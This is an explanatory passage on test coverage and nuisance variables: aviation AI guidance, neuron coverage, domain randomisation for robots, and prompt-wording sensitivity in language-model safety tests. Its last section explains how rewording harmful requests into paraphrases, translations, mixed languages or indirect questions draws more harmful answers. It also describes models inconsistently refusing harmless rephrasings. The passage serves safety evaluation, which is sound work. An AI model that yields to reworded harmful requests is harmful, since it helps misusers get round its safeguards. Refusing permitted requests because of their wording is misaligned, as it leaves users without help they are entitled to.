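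The guidance does not specify how small the boxes should be. The company also sets, and must document, the acceptable levels for measures such as robustness. EASA is stricter about reusing test data, and warns that if a model does badly and the company retrains it, the old test set may no longer be valid and the company may need a new one.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried counting boxes for VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, divided its inputs like this:

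| Input | Range | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the steps gives 55,296,000 boxes. The team then treated the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as fixed, which left 192,000. They had 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations, but these fell into only 6,455 boxes, or 3.4 per cent, with an average of about 300 points in each.

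The researchers then removed boxes they considered irrelevant to a collision. They counted a height difference of less than 100 feet as a near-collision. With six seconds left, an aircraft that can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of 320 feet, so they ignored height differences above 420 feet. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart. That left 76,416 boxes, of which the simulations had covered 2.6 per cent. The program lists the empty boxes, and engineers can write a new scenario for each one.

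The list of gaps is useful, but the largest cuts came from decisions about what to include. Even full coverage of the remaining boxes wouldn't show how the system handles another aircraft that is climbing, because the other aircraft flew level in the simulations. Removing boxes in which the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the system gives sensible advice there. If it wrongly told a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, the fault would be in a box that the researchers had removed. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a box counts as covered after a single scenario, even if the system behaved incorrectly.

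Vertical speed is a number with known limits, but for pictures EASA concedes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". One alternative it discusses is a separate program that estimates whether new data come from the intended distribution. This program could flag a strange background that nobody had listed, but its standard for what is strange comes only from data that someone collected for it. EASA also wants tests with data from outside the ODD, and with "adversarial" inputs that don't follow from any written requirement but might make the model fail.

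None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a draft of the next version of its guidance, which it describes as covering more kinds of AI, including systems that operate with nobody present (EASA, 2026).

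The aviation industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 with members from companies, authorities and universities. EUROCAE publishes the names of its working group's chairs, who are engineers from Airbus and Thales, so outsiders can learn more about who is making the choices for this standard than about who made them for ISO's pedestrian dummies.

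SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft whose first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. That edition also excludes anything more critical than level C, on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The committee's presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If so, it matters whether a model must reach the threshold on average or for each pair of conditions, because a model can reach it on average and still nearly always fail in one condition.

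The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

### An umbrella lowers the score

Each of these measures is the share of a list that the tests cover, so adding a forgotten condition to the list can lower the score, just as deleting low sun raised it in the motorway example. The 15 runs above cover all 405 pairs. Adding umbrellas as an eleventh factor with three levels (none, closed or open) raises the total to 495 pairs. If the dummy never carried an umbrella, the same runs cover the original 405 and the 30 that pair "none" with each level of the other factors, so coverage drops from 100 to 88 per cent.

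In *Conversations*, a Dr. Dobb's Journal interview about combinatorial testing, the interviewee says that testers have to identify the factors and their possible values before the method can work. Running more tests or covering larger combinations doesn't remove that requirement. A tester could run all 59,049 combinations of the listed factors and still never test an open umbrella if nobody had included it in the list.

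### Counting neurons

*Neuron coverage* seems to avoid the problem because the network itself supplies the list. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which turns the signals it receives into a number and passes it on. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, adapted an idea from ordinary software, where testers measure how many lines of code have run. That measure is of little use for a network, because the program runs nearly the same lines for every picture. Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead:

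neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

In a network with eight neurons, if one picture activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 5, coverage is four out of eight, or 50 per cent. A third picture that activates only neurons 1 and 5 does not increase coverage, however different it looks to a person.

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters pictures until the networks disagree, while also trying to activate unused neurons. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the altered pictures. But the tester still decides which alterations the program may make, so if they allow only changes in lighting, the program won't add umbrellas.

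Neuron coverage also varies widely between networks. The 10,000 test pictures in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks that Pei and colleagues tested. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent. The output threshold above which a neuron counts as covered may partly explain the difference. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets the threshold at zero, while Pei and colleagues used 0.25 in one of their experiments. A developer who is free to choose the threshold can therefore raise the score by lowering the threshold, without running another test.

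### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that unusual inputs still produced errors after coverage reached 100 per cent.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network so that the inputs would also activate more neurons and so raise coverage. The resulting tests found fewer faults and used less natural pictures, and the networks' answers to them were less evenly spread. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already compared 100 networks and found little connection between coverage and robustness.

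*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated another critical study with a larger network and higher-resolution pictures. Methods that aimed for coverage again found fewer faults than methods that searched directly for errors by calculating which small changes to a picture would most affect the output. But retraining a network on errors from the direct search did not fix the faults the coverage methods had found. So coverage may still help testers find some faults they would otherwise miss, even if it is a poor measure of a test's quality.

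The comparison between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak, but *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from it. In ordinary code, covering more statements makes a tester more likely to find a problem, because no test can reveal a fault in a line that has never run. A network usually spreads a task over many neurons, and the error may lie in how they work together. Neuron coverage checks only that each neuron has been active at some point, much as a tester might check that every level of every factor has appeared once without looking at the pairs.

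Some newer measures therefore count combinations of neurons in the same layer, an idea taken directly from combinatorial testing. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare several others and offer a tool that calculates them. They tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. One measure, *k-multisection coverage*, divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside that range.

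Boundary coverage comes closest to detecting a missing factor. If a picture of a pedestrian under an umbrella pushes some neurons beyond anything they produced in training, the picture is unusual for this network, even though nobody listed umbrellas. However, the tester must already have such a picture. Without one, the tester sees only that the tests have never pushed certain neurons that far. The tests may lack umbrellas, fog or something else, or there may be no realistic picture that would push those neurons further.

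A neuron coverage score can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In a network like Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon classifier, ordinary test pictures could activate every neuron, including those that respond to location. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, but the tester would still not know that the network relied on location.

Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of inputs and coverage of what the network has learned as complementary. EASA's checklist for deciding whether a company has finished verifying a trained model includes requirements and ODD parameters but not neurons. Calculating neuron coverage requires access to the network, so NHTSA and Euro NCAP, which test finished cars on a track, would have to ask the carmaker for the figure.

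## Domain randomisation in robot training

Developers can vary nuisance variables in training as well as in testing. Robotics engineers often do this in simulation, because a robot learning by trial and error may need millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on real hardware. No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so a *policy*, the program that picks the robot's next action, can learn a shortcut that relies on a quirk of the simulator and fails on the real robot. *Domain randomisation* means drawing the simulator's settings at random during training so that the model works under many of them. The engineers choose which settings to vary, and the test is whether the policy works in the real world.

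### One policy for many simulated worlds

Engineers first list the simulator's settings, such as friction, the weight of an object and the brightness of the lamps, and give each one a range or a probability distribution. At the start of every *episode*, or attempt at the task, the computer draws a new value for each setting. It trains a single policy to get the best average score over all these draws. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the goal as

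max over θ of E[ *J*(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from *p*,

where ξ is one set of drawn values, *p* is the distribution the engineers chose, π_θ is the policy with its adjustable numbers θ, and *J* is its score under those values. Conditions to which *p* gives no probability have no influence on the policy.

*TDC* (2026) trains robots for tasks such as wiping a whiteboard. Each episode gets one of 27 background images and a lamp with a random colour temperature. The temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 6,500 kelvin and a standard deviation of 500, so about 95 per cent of episodes fall between 5,500 and 7,500 kelvin. Many household bulbs give a warm light of about 2,700 kelvin, which is far outside that range.

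### Random colours and patterns

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They used eight simple shapes, such as a cone and a cube, and only simulated pictures. In each picture, the program varied:

- the position and surface pattern of everything on the table, including up to ten other objects
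- the patterns on the table, floor, background and robot
- the number and position of the lights
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the noise in the image.

The surfaces were deliberately unrealistic, with plain colours, gradients or checks. Because the target's colour was also random, the network had to rely on size and shape. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation".

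They tested the networks on 480 real pictures. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

The team then removed one kind of variation at a time from training and measured the average error on real pictures again:

| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
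|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No other objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

A network trained without other objects in the scene did almost as well as the full version on a bare table, but its error on a cluttered table was four times the full version's. Varying colour, light and camera position in training did not prepare it for clutter. New variations of a factor that had been included in training caused less trouble. After training with geometric shapes as clutter, the robot picked out a can of Spam from among unfamiliar groceries in nine of ten attempts.

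### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied domain randomisation to movement as well as vision. The team trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to one target position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

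The team set the ranges themselves. They recorded the real hand's movements, adjusted 264 values in the simulator to match, and centred many of the ranges on the results. These are some of them:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95–105% of the starting value |
| Mass of the object and parts of the hand | 50–150% |
| Surface friction | 70–130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30–300% |
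| Camera position | Within 1.5 mm |
| Colour of the hand | Any |
| Number of lamps | 4–6 |
| Image contrast | 50–150% |

They also added effects that the simulator lacked, including delays, slack in the hand's tendons and small random pushes on the block.

The team kept other nuisance variables away from the policy. The hand's touch sensors also respond to air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate, so the team did not give the policy their readings. When cameras tracked the block, the team found that it helped to use a white background and wipe the block with a sticky cloth between trials. The real conditions were therefore quite controlled, although the policy had trained in a wide range of simulated ones.

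The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row over ten trials when everything was randomised in training, and zero when nothing was. The median was two when the team left out either the variation in physical settings or the added effects. Randomisation also slowed training. To reach the same performance in simulation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience instead of three, which took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half on OpenAI's computers.

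The hand did badly with a sphere, managing only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not randomised any settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details missing from the simulation, such as the screw holes in the hand. Blocks sometimes caught in those holes too. Outsiders can judge these explanations because the team published its list of settings, which carmakers rarely do.

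### Ranges that widen automatically

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 policy and found that its average had fallen from 18.8 targets to 4.0. They had since changed the hand, for example by extending the rubber on the fingertips. They presumed that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop, which would mean that the old randomisation ranges had suited one particular version of the hand.

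Their new method, *automatic domain randomisation*, let a program set the ranges during training:

1. Each physical setting starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. In half of the episodes, the program picks one setting at random and fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range. It draws the other settings as usual.
3. After 240 episodes at that limit, the program averages the number of targets the policy reached.
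4. If the average is at least 20, the program moves the limit outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inwards.

The simulator multiplies the cube's normal width by *e*^(0.15λ), and each step changes λ by 0.02. One step therefore changes the width of a 5.7 cm cube by about 0.17 mm. By the end of training, the width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, about 50 steps in each direction. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

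The program set only the width of each range. The team still chose which settings to vary, including more than 30 physical ones for the Rubik's cube, as well as the formulas and the thresholds.

They first compared the two methods on the old block task, with these average numbers of targets reached:

| Ranges used in training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the team in 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
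| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first method, because the team had not retuned the 2018 ranges for the altered hand. But anyone choosing between the first two policies by their simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. Simulated scores were even more misleading for the network that located the Rubik's cube. Without randomisation, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real pictures. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

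Ordinary software worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, and the hand carried them out. All ten trials for each policy used the same scramble of 26 quarter-turns of a face. The team counted how often the hand completed the first half, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns, and how often it solved the whole cube.

| Ranges used in training | How the robot tracked the faces | 15 turns | 26 turns |
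|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the team | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically, several months | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI says on its website that the robot solves the cube 60 per cent of the time, but that figure is for the easier task with sensors inside the cube. The 20 per cent figure for the hardest scrambles comes from two successes in ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

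### A glove, a blanket and a toy giraffe

The team also disturbed the real hand in ways they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues report that the hand could still turn faces and flip the cube several times under all these conditions, but they did not measure how often it succeeded.

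MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reports that the hand solved the cube with the glove on, with fingers tied and while the giraffe prodded it. The paper doesn't claim this. In *An Agile Robotic Hand That Can Solve Rubik’s Cubes*, Dorn quotes the researchers as saying that the hand managed most moves under every disturbance, "though not at peak performance".

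These trials show that a policy can cope with some disturbances that nobody simulated, but most of them affected quantities that the team had varied in training. A glove changes the friction between the fingers and the cube, and training included many levels of friction. A poke from a toy giraffe pushes the cube, much as the simulator's random forces did. The blanket is harder to explain this way, since the list of visual variations contained nothing like it. The team chose the disturbances and did not say whether it had tried others that stopped the hand, so the trials can't show how often the policy would cope with a new one.

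Akkaya and colleagues found firmer evidence in simulation, where they ran 10,000 trials of the hand flipping the cube repeatedly. In one version, they disabled a random joint after the tenth flip, although broken joints were not among the variations used in training. Failures rose sharply, then fell as the hand continued, but performance never fully recovered. The policy controlling the hand has a memory of recent events, which appears to let it work out how the hand is behaving and adjust. Even without a fault, the policy took about 1.6 seconds longer on the first flip than on later ones, and it slowed again when the researchers erased its memory.

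Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that automatic widening can't vary an effect the simulator lacks, so they added a second neural network with random settings and replaced it in every episode. This network interfered with the hand's movements and pushed on parts of the cube. In simulated tests, this worked better than training an opponent to make the policy fail, which they attribute to the greater variety of disturbances. Engineers can therefore prepare a policy for some causes they haven't thought of if those causes act through pushes or altered movements, but random pushes wouldn't help a camera recognise a cube with unfamiliar stickers.

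### When theory guarantees success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which a policy trained this way must do well. They consider a set of *M* simulated worlds, each with its own friction, weights and so on, and assume that the real world is one of them, though the policy doesn't know which. The *gap* is the difference between the best possible score in the real world and the trained policy's score there.

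Over *H* steps, the worst possible gap is proportional to *H*. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy for the average simulated world has a gap of at most

*C* · *D* · √(*M*³ *H* log(*MH*)),

where *C* is a constant and *D* limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Leaving aside the logarithm, a task with 100 times as many steps has a bound only ten times as large, so the guaranteed loss per step falls to a tenth. The policy needs a memory for this, because it has to use its early steps to work out which world it is in. OpenAI's 2018 results agree, since the median on the real hand was 13 targets for the policy with memory and about three for versions without it.

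A setting such as friction can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The proof then holds only if similar worlds give the policy similar scores. It also replaces part of the bound with a division by ν, the probability that a randomly drawn world is close to the real one, so there is no guarantee if ν is zero.

This also shows how wide ranges can be a disadvantage. If ten settings vary independently and the real value of each is well inside its range, doubling the width of every range makes a draw close to reality 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. Other things being equal, that part of the bound becomes 1,024 times larger. But the bound describes the worst case, and OpenAI's robot hand improved as its ranges widened.

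Two of the assumptions are hard to meet. One is that the robot can get from any situation to any other, but a hand that has dropped a cube on the floor can't pick it up again. The other is that the real world lies within, or very close to, the simulated family. Varying friction or weight won't add screw holes to a simulator that lacks them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which analyses fitting the distribution to recorded data, makes the same assumption about the real world. Engineers therefore can't use the theory to check whether their list is complete. Manufacturers of automated cars face a similar problem when they have to show under the UN rules that their simulations are credible.

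### How wide the ranges should be

Randomisation ranges can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in following forward speed commands was 0.20 m/s with the medium ranges, 0.27 m/s with the wide ones and 0.35 m/s with the narrow ones. The errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed, so the best width depends on what the engineers measure.

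A policy trained on very wide ranges tends to be cautious. One trained to walk on both ice and rubber, for instance, may take short, slow steps on an ordinary floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises engineers to measure the robot first and then randomise around whatever remains uncertain. They should also test the policy on values they kept out of training.

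The same work warns against implausible combinations of settings, which can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. Drawing every setting independently makes such combinations likely. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the software draws static and sliding friction separately, then lowers the sliding friction if it is higher than the static friction, which would be physically impossible. Engineers can make a correction like this only if they know how the settings are related.

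The bicycle team varied fewer settings than an earlier project but over wider ranges, which made the system easier to tune. Randomising the strength of the motors' response did not clearly help on the real robot. In simulation, policies did about equally well with and without randomisation, so the team could not have used simulated scores to choose which settings to randomise.

Some engineers still choose ranges largely by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures and found that randomisation greatly improved performance on the real robot. But the researchers say they did not tune the ranges extensively, and they leave a more systematic method to future work. In *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a kitchen robot, objects can be any colour, but cabinet heights average 85 cm with a standard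 deviation of 3 cm, so a cabinet of 75 cm or less would appear in fewer than one episode in a thousand. That height distribution may suit the kitchens the researchers had in mind, but it would be a poor guide to how the robot will perform in an older house.

Engineers can also mix simulated training with recordings from the real robot. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average. In another 2025 study, Wei and colleagues had a robot push objects across a flat surface. Simulated data raised its success rates two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew. Real recordings can include worn rubber, screw holes and other details that nobody thought to simulate, but only if those details are present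 during recording. A laboratory that always uses the same table and lamps will therefore need to move them around.

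## Wording and test-like cues in language-model safety tests

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, receives its task as text called a *prompt*, and people can phrase the same request in many ways. A ten-word sentence in which each word has two acceptable substitutes can be written in more than 59,000 ways. Users also make typing errors, leave out commas or paste in part of an email. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, usually includes only one wording of each question.

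Rewording a prompt takes a few seconds, while testing how a car reacts to a dummy in a different coat requires booking a track and re-dressing the dummy. It is harder to decide whether two wordings ask for the same thing, and the model should behave the same way only if they do.

### A colon or a space

Early studies avoided that problem by keeping the wording fixed. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of a prompt, such as whether a label read "Passage:" or "PASSAGE", or whether the answer options had letters or Roman numerals. They ran 53 tasks on models of the time, including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with ten randomly chosen formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was 76 points.

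The format could also change which model looked better. When one Llama 2 model beat another of a different size by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that it lost by at least two points in another format. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so someone who had used only one of the formats would have been confident in the ranking it gave.

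Sclar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the formats with the highest and lowest scores. It splits its search evenly between the two and tests the formats that seem most promising on more questions. Searching 320 formats on GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. The researchers handwrote the rules for which formats count as equivalent, so even this search covered only the variations they had thought of.

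In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues urged evaluators to use many prompts per task instead of one. By then researchers had linked several of these sensitivities to shortcuts. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe models that favour whichever answer comes first or last in a list. They also cite a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages where each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The method is the same for any shift, but GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones, and under 3 per cent for all the others tested. In the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, larger models were no less prone to shortcuts than smaller ones, and sometimes more so.

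### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Those models are now old, and on some tests rewording hardly changes their successors' answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave both versions to eight models, ten times each. The average scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models gave the same answers to paraphrased questions about values every time, while people did so about 85 per cent of the time.

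But a model that copes with one kind of variation may not cope with another. In the same benchmark, reversing the order of the answers to a survey question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing a particular answer by 4.4 percentage points. One model's answers didn't change, while those of another, from Mistral, shifted by 10.6 points.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models' consistency on questions that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of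 prompts correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 per cent when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best on this stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

The exam consists of questions that models find unusually hard, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The consistency score also combines repeated tries with changes to wording and pictures. Since 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, wording may account for a small part of the drop. The result therefore doesn't mean that the best models fail one everyday question in seven when someone rewords it.

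Google's researchers chose the variants and have released only about a fifth of the prompts. This will make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test than it was for carmakers to tune cars to Euro NCAP's old test points.

Other benchmark designers fix the wording of a prompt when scores are sensitive to it. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how unusual models' descriptions of alien creatures are. When the researchers reworded the prompt in five ways, the scores changed and the ranking of the models held only partly. They therefore tell users to keep the exact wording and not to compare scores from different wordings. This makes comparisons between models fair, but the ranking may apply only to that prompt.

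### Harmful answers in five wordings

Safety tests often check whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 such requests from two public collections and put each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect question. They sent the same texts to five models, which were not the newest, and had another model judge whether each answer contained usable harmful content. A human checked 185 answers and mostly agreed with the judge.

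The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer harmful answers to each of the four new forms than to the original. But it failed on different requests in different forms, so nearly twice as many requests drew a harmful answer in at least one form as in the original alone. A tester who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that rewording made the model safer. No form was the most dangerous for every model, so a tester couldn't have used a single worst wording for all of them.

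Repeating the original wording would not have revealed this. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes *sampling stability*, whether a model behaves the same when a prompt is repeated, from *perturbation stability*, whether it behaves the same when irrelevant details change. Zhou and colleagues ran each original request five times on two of the models, using the least random setting. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always phrased its answer differently, but neither model switched between safe and harmful answers to the same request. A tester who relied on repeats would have thought the results were highly reliable.

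Rewording can also change the intent of a request. The judge rated only 82 per cent of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, because some had become general enquiries that a model could reasonably answer. Excluding the rewordings that had lost the original intent made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer fell from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent.

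Three of the four new forms also came from the same translation software, so they may share quirks. Zhou and colleagues calculate that one form finds on average 53 per cent of the failures found by at least one of the five, and that three forms find 85 per cent. They add that these figures describe only their five forms, so a sixth could lower both.

The models were inconsistent with harmless requests too. For 6 to 18 per cent of harmless prompts, they answered the original but refused some new form of it. An overall refusal rate can fail to show this, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) argues from a collection of about 10,000 paraphrased prompts. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 10 per cent of harmless prompts. One refuses every wording of a tenth of the requests, perhaps all those about medicines, while the other refuses a tenth of the wordings of every request. The first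 follows a rule that its developer can find and correct. A user refused by the second can probably get an answer by rephrasing the question, but won't know what was wrong with the first attempt.

### Twenty paraphrases

Suppose a model handles a request safely in any given wording with a probability of 0.98, and a tester tries 20 wordings. If the results are independent, the probability that it passes all 20 is

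0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A model that looks 98 per cent safe on a benchmark with one wording of each request would fail about a third of the requests in at least one of 20 wordings.

Independence is doubtful, however, because a model that misjudges a request in one wording has often misjudged what the request is for, and will then misjudge other wordings too. A pass rate of 0.98 is compatible with the model passing all 20 wordings of anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent of requests. That share is 98 per cent if the same 2 per cent of requests fail in every wording, and 60 per cent if a different 2 per cent fail in each.

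In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to between 4.3 and 7.0 per cent of requests, depending on the form of the request. If failures had been independent across forms, about 26 per cent of requests would have drawn a harmful answer in at least one form, but only 12.4 per cent did. For all five models, failures overlapped much more than independence would predict. A tester who multiplies probabilities will therefore overstate the risk, one who tests a single wording will understate it, and either would have to run several wordings to learn the size of the error.

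Which figure matters depends on who picks the wording. Someone with an innocent question usually asks once, in their own words, so the average over common wordings describes their experience fairly well. Someone who wants harmful help can reword a refused request and try again, so the share of harmful requests that the model helps with in at least one wording is closer to the real risk. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help make a weapon needs the wording that gets the most help from the model.

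### Who chooses the wording

In the EU, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. The chapter's chairs were independent experts, who took comments from developers, civil society and other researchers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.)

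CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these companies to test their models. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which is law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin to enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

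The code calls for evaluations with "internal validity", which means results that are as accurate as possible within the test setting. Its glossary lists ways to show this, including large samples, controls for spurious correlations, and repeated runs under different conditions that vary parts of the evaluation, such as "the strength of prompts". But the list begins with "may be shown by, e.g.", so a developer can use a large sample with a single wording and still cite one of the listed methods. The code doesn't mention paraphrases, formatting or the order of answers, and it leaves the developer to decide whether to vary anything and what to vary.

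It is more demanding about finding the most effective prompts. A developer testing for dangerous abilities must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as well as the people who might misuse it. Tests of safeguards must include deliberate attempts to get around them. Both requirements lead a developer to search for the wording with the worst consequences, but a developer can meet them without measuring how a model responds to the different ways ordinary people ask.

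Developers must normally also have independent evaluators test the model, and the code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. An outside evaluator could paraphrase the prompts without showing them to the developer beforehand, much as NHTSA picks a speed without telling the carmaker. This would cost far less than a track test, but the prompts would not stay secret for long if the evaluator ran them on the developer's servers.

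The public may not learn which wordings a safety test used. A developer has to keep a detailed description of its evaluations for the EU's AI Office, which can ask to see it. The developer only has to publish a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only if publication is necessary for dealing with the risks.

Developers usually publish test results in a *system card*, a report released with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the code's requirement to bring out a model's full abilities. The models covered include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model may process in cyber tests, and weapons tests that report whether any of five tries succeeded. Such a score helps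 estimate what a model can do at its best, but it is wrong for refusals, where one harmful answer in five should count as a failure.

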